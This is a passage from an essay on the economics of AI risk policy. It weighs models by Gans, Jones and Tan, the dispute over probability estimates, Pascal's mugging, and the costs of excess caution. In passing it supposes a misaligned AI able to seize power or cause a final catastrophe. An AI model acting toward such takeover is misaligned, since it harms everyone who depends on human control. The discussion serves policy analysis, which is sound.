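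The most disputed assumption is that people learn just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning through use. Researchers can study a program's direct effects in a laboratory, but they may miss what happens when people change their behaviour. For example, generative AI could discourage students by making their work harder to assess, yet help them in the long run by giving each one personal tuition. Settling that question requires seeing how schools and students use it.

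In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of possible users who have adopted AI. If people can reverse adoption, they should adopt fully at once as long as

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0,

where *b* is the benefit in each period, *d* is the damage if AI is harmful, *μ* is the probability that it is, and *δ* is how much people value the second period relative to the first. The last term is the benefit of going on to use AI that has proved safe. It can justify adoption even when the expected damage in the first period exceeds the benefit, as it did with the harm of 150.

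Gans gets more complicated results when people can't reverse adoption. He calls people optimists if they would expect AI's benefits to exceed its damage even without learning anything more, and pessimists if they would not.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, while pessimists may speed up or try a little |
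| Without use | No change | Optimists may slow down, while pessimists do not change |

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors. So the two sides could agree on what to do about a particular product if they agreed on how people would discover its harms and whether people could withdraw it.

Gans wrote mainly about harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and weaker cybersecurity, and his argument is a good one for those. It is much harder to apply to a final failure, because he assumes that damage grows in proportion to use. In the earlier example of a permanent harm of 1,000, a trial at 1 per cent of full scale that reliably revealed the danger would be worth 0.1 − 1 + 9 = 8.1 if it could do only 1 per cent of the harm, nearly as much as waiting for research. If it could do all of the harm, it would be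 worth about −91. Testing a tutoring program in a few schools limits how many pupils it can harm, but a single copy of an AI able to seize power could cause a final failure.

Some learning can take place between the laboratory and the market. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must test it in a restricted setting. After the test, the regulator decides whether to allow release or have the algorithm withdrawn. This would be the best policy for many systems. For the most capable ones, its value depends on whether behaviour in the restricted setting predicts behaviour outside it, and those who hold the irreversibility view deny that it does.

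### Growth against extinction

In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), consumption grows by 10 per cent each year that people use AI, but each of those years also carries a small chance of human extinction. People have to decide how long to use AI before they stop and live on what they have gained.

People should continue with AI as long as the yearly growth rate exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life. Jones measures that value in years of consumption. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so he puts it at six. A 1 per cent risk is then equivalent to losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain from growth. A 2 per cent risk is equivalent to losing 12 per cent, so people should stop immediately.

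As people grow richer, they have more to lose and value extra consumption less, so eventually they should stop even at the lower risk. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Years of use at a 1% yearly risk | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | At a 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
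| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | Stop at once |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | Stop at once |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | Stop at once |

Jones says he made up the risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. His results are too sensitive to the size of the risk to guide a government, since no one can distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 2 per cent one. But they weaken the common argument that AI's benefits could be large enough to justify almost any gamble. With a risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite consumption would add only a limited amount to a person's welfare, because each extra dollar is worth so much less than the one before.

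Jones makes an exception for longer lives, because extra years do not lose their value as quickly as extra possessions, and AI would be saving lives as well as putting them at risk. If ordinary causes kill 1 per cent of people a year and AI halves that, a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of extinction leaves each person about as likely to survive the year as before. Someone who counts only people now alive could accept that exchange, but someone who also counts future generations would find it much worse, because extinction, unlike ordinary deaths, prevents later people from existing.

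People would also disagree about the gamble even if they agreed on the odds. According to Jones, the poor should be more willing than the rich to risk their lives for a much higher standard of living. Yet a few companies in rich countries make most of the decisions, and they have their own reasons to accept risk.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The winner takes nearly everything, but if the system is misaligned, both suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it. The catastrophe therefore cancels out when a racer compares going first with letting its rival go first. As a result, each racer deploys earlier than would be best for the two together, however terrible the catastrophe. Smaller disasters do not slow the race in this model either, because the prize remains. Tan proposes making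 developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's gains with the loser.

The catastrophe cancels out only if the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system. If a racer's restraint led its rival to slow down too, or gave both time to make their systems safer, the catastrophe would no longer cancel out. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first, but says the model describes the situation before a race begins. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that companies will sometimes hold back during a race. Even so, a company's willingness to take a risk is poor evidence that the risk is acceptable to everyone else who bears it.

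### Whether anyone can use probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that officials can base policy on the probability of an AI catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative because they think research could settle whether the risk is real, as measurement did for the asteroid YR4. They contrast this with nuclear war. An analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent is mostly uncertain about how events will unfold, and more research probably won't reduce that uncertainty.

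Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the *expected utility* approach to policy, in which officials multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each policy and choose the policy with the highest total. A car insurer can estimate probabilities from records of many accidents, and a poker player can calculate them from the cards in the deck. For AI catastrophe there are no records of similar events and no precise model, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published probabilities as personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

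Forecasts give them some support. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Spread evenly over the years, the experts' figure is about 1 in 2,600 a year and the superforecasters' about 1 in 20,000. The British limit of 1 in 10,000 lies between the two, so a regulator would have to decide which group to believe before applying it.

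The AI Futures Project replies that the risk of nuclear war is also hard to estimate. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16 per cent and another quarter put it above 40. In a separate exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of a person's yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. Someone who knew the future would give both nuclear war and AI catastrophe a probability of either 0 or 100 per cent, but everyone else has to start from past cases and adjust for what is new. The organisation accepts that this is harder for AI, but considers the difference only one of degree.

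The distinction is still useful, although that reply is right that the boundary is blurred. Suppose the yearly risk of a final failure is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent, which averages 1 per cent. The chance of surviving fifty years is then about 68 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent if the yearly risk were known to be 1 per cent, because there may be no danger at all.

Waiting before an irreversible choice has option value when research can remove the uncertainty. Astronomers had time to keep measuring YR4 because it was not due until 2032. If research could show whether catastrophic misalignment is a real danger, that is a reason to do the research before building a system that might cause it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to want governments to pay for such research, but their classification gives no reason to proceed in the meantime.

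Officials can also sometimes act without a precise probability. If the permanent harm is 1,000, adopting at once is better than waiting for research only if the chance of danger is below 1 per cent. A minister who can only place the chance between 5 and 50 per cent therefore knows enough to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, as they did with the British limit.

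The AI Futures Project's second reply is that ignoring a risk because it is uncertain amounts to assuming safety. Its example is COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the virus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought that the world seldom changes so quickly and that the worst outcomes were unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. According to the AI Futures Project, many people said there was "no evidence" of a coming pandemic because the prediction still depended on assumptions, when they should have acted on their best guess.

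The comparison with COVID-19 is limited because pandemics had happened before, and in early 2020 doctors could count the patients. The AI Futures Project answers that people did not treat COVID-19 as a familiar risk at the time. It also acknowledges that other scares proved unfounded, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. Early action on COVID-19 looks sensible because much of it was cheap. A government that ordered masks and tests in February would have lost little if the virus had faded. The example is therefore good support for cheap early precautions against AI, but weaker support for expensive or permanent ones.

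Another worry is that expected utility can justify almost anything if the imagined harm is large enough. If someone claims a one-in-a-trillion chance that a new kind of toaster will destroy a future civilisation of 10^30 people, the expected loss is 10^18 lives, and by this reasoning a government should ban the toaster whatever the evidence. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. The problem is a serious objection to arguments that combine a probability nobody can support with an astronomical number of future lives. Such arguments could paralyse a government, since somebody could always invent an equally vast harm that would follow from the ban.

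The case for caution about AI does not have to take this form. Yudkowsky thinks a catastrophe is likely. Even at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, the expected loss among the eight billion people now alive is about 30 million lives, not counting future people. That is large enough to justify considerable expense, but not by itself every proposed restriction. The probability still needs support from evidence about how AI systems behave, and the assessment of each restriction has to include the harm it would do.

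### What too much caution costs

Countries have sometimes caused serious harm by avoiding a conspicuous risk. After the Fukushima accident, Germany shut down nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel in their place. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the resulting air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Few of the victims could have known why they fell ill, so the public pressed less for a change of policy than it would have after a reactor accident.

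Even the prospect of stricter rules can discourage useful work. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it became possible that product liability would be extended. Restrictions on AI could similarly delay medicines or teaching tools that would never have endangered anyone. A rule that covers only the most capable systems does less to discourage useful work than one that covers AI in general, provided that the benefits people want don't depend on those systems.

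Restrictions can also give governments power that they later abuse or refuse to give up. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan expect demands for control to grow as AI improves and other dual-use technologies follow it. They ask advocates of restrictions whether they would stop at restricting open-weight models, at requiring official approval for every new model, or at limiting researchers' movement between countries.

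A restriction on AI can also be irreversible if it creates an authority that nobody can later abolish. Legislators can preserve option value, the benefit of being able to change course later, by limiting a rule to systems above a stated level of capability, letting courts review it, and making it expire unless they renew it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock go further and argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to preserve such options.

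Excessive caution can also weaken a society's defences. If rules keep the best models from the people who protect hospitals and power grids, those people may be less prepared when attackers get similar models. Better defences reduce the harm from a survivable failure, so people can reasonably accept a higher probability of one.

### When accepting imperfection is rational

In the two-period worked example, let *b* be the gain in each period, *q* the chance that the technology is dangerous and *H* the harm if it is. If research will reveal any danger during the first period, people should adopt the technology now only if *b* > *qH*. If only use can reveal it, they should adopt now if (2 − *q*)*b* > *qH* and otherwise never adopt. With a gain of 10 per period and a 10 per cent chance of danger, adopting now is worthwhile if the harm would be less than 100 in the first case and less than 190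 in the second.

Accepting imperfection is therefore rational if people could still stop and recover after a failure, if the benefits (including the lessons they would learn) exceed the expected harm, and if there is no safer way to learn the same lessons. A hospital can reasonably try an imperfect program for predicting sepsis if doctors still examine the patients, someone compares the predictions with the outcomes, and the hospital can switch the program off. Demanding perfection from that program would be irrational, because the doctors it assists make mistakes too.

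If a failure could be final, the harm *H* includes everything people would otherwise have had afterwards, and they can't count on learning from it. Their estimate of the risk has to cover every system and year in which the failure could happen, because a risk that looks small for one release can be large over a hundred. Accepting the risk is rational only if the total is low enough for the benefits to outweigh it, and only if no safer course, such as more research, a delay or a weaker system, would be better overall. Learning by doing is no reason to run a system when only running it could reveal the danger and the first run could do all the harm.

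The acceptable risk from AI need not be zero. People who refuse a technology also face dangers that it might have prevented, and a small risk from AI could be worth taking if AI greatly reduced a larger one, such as the risk of an engineered pandemic. But the people proposing this would need evidence of how large the risk from AI is and how much AI would reduce the other risk. Society's tolerance of faulty boilers, websites and hospital software does not show that the risk from AI is small.

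People also have to repeat the calculation as systems change. The AI Security Institute did so too late when it gave more capable agents open access to the internet.
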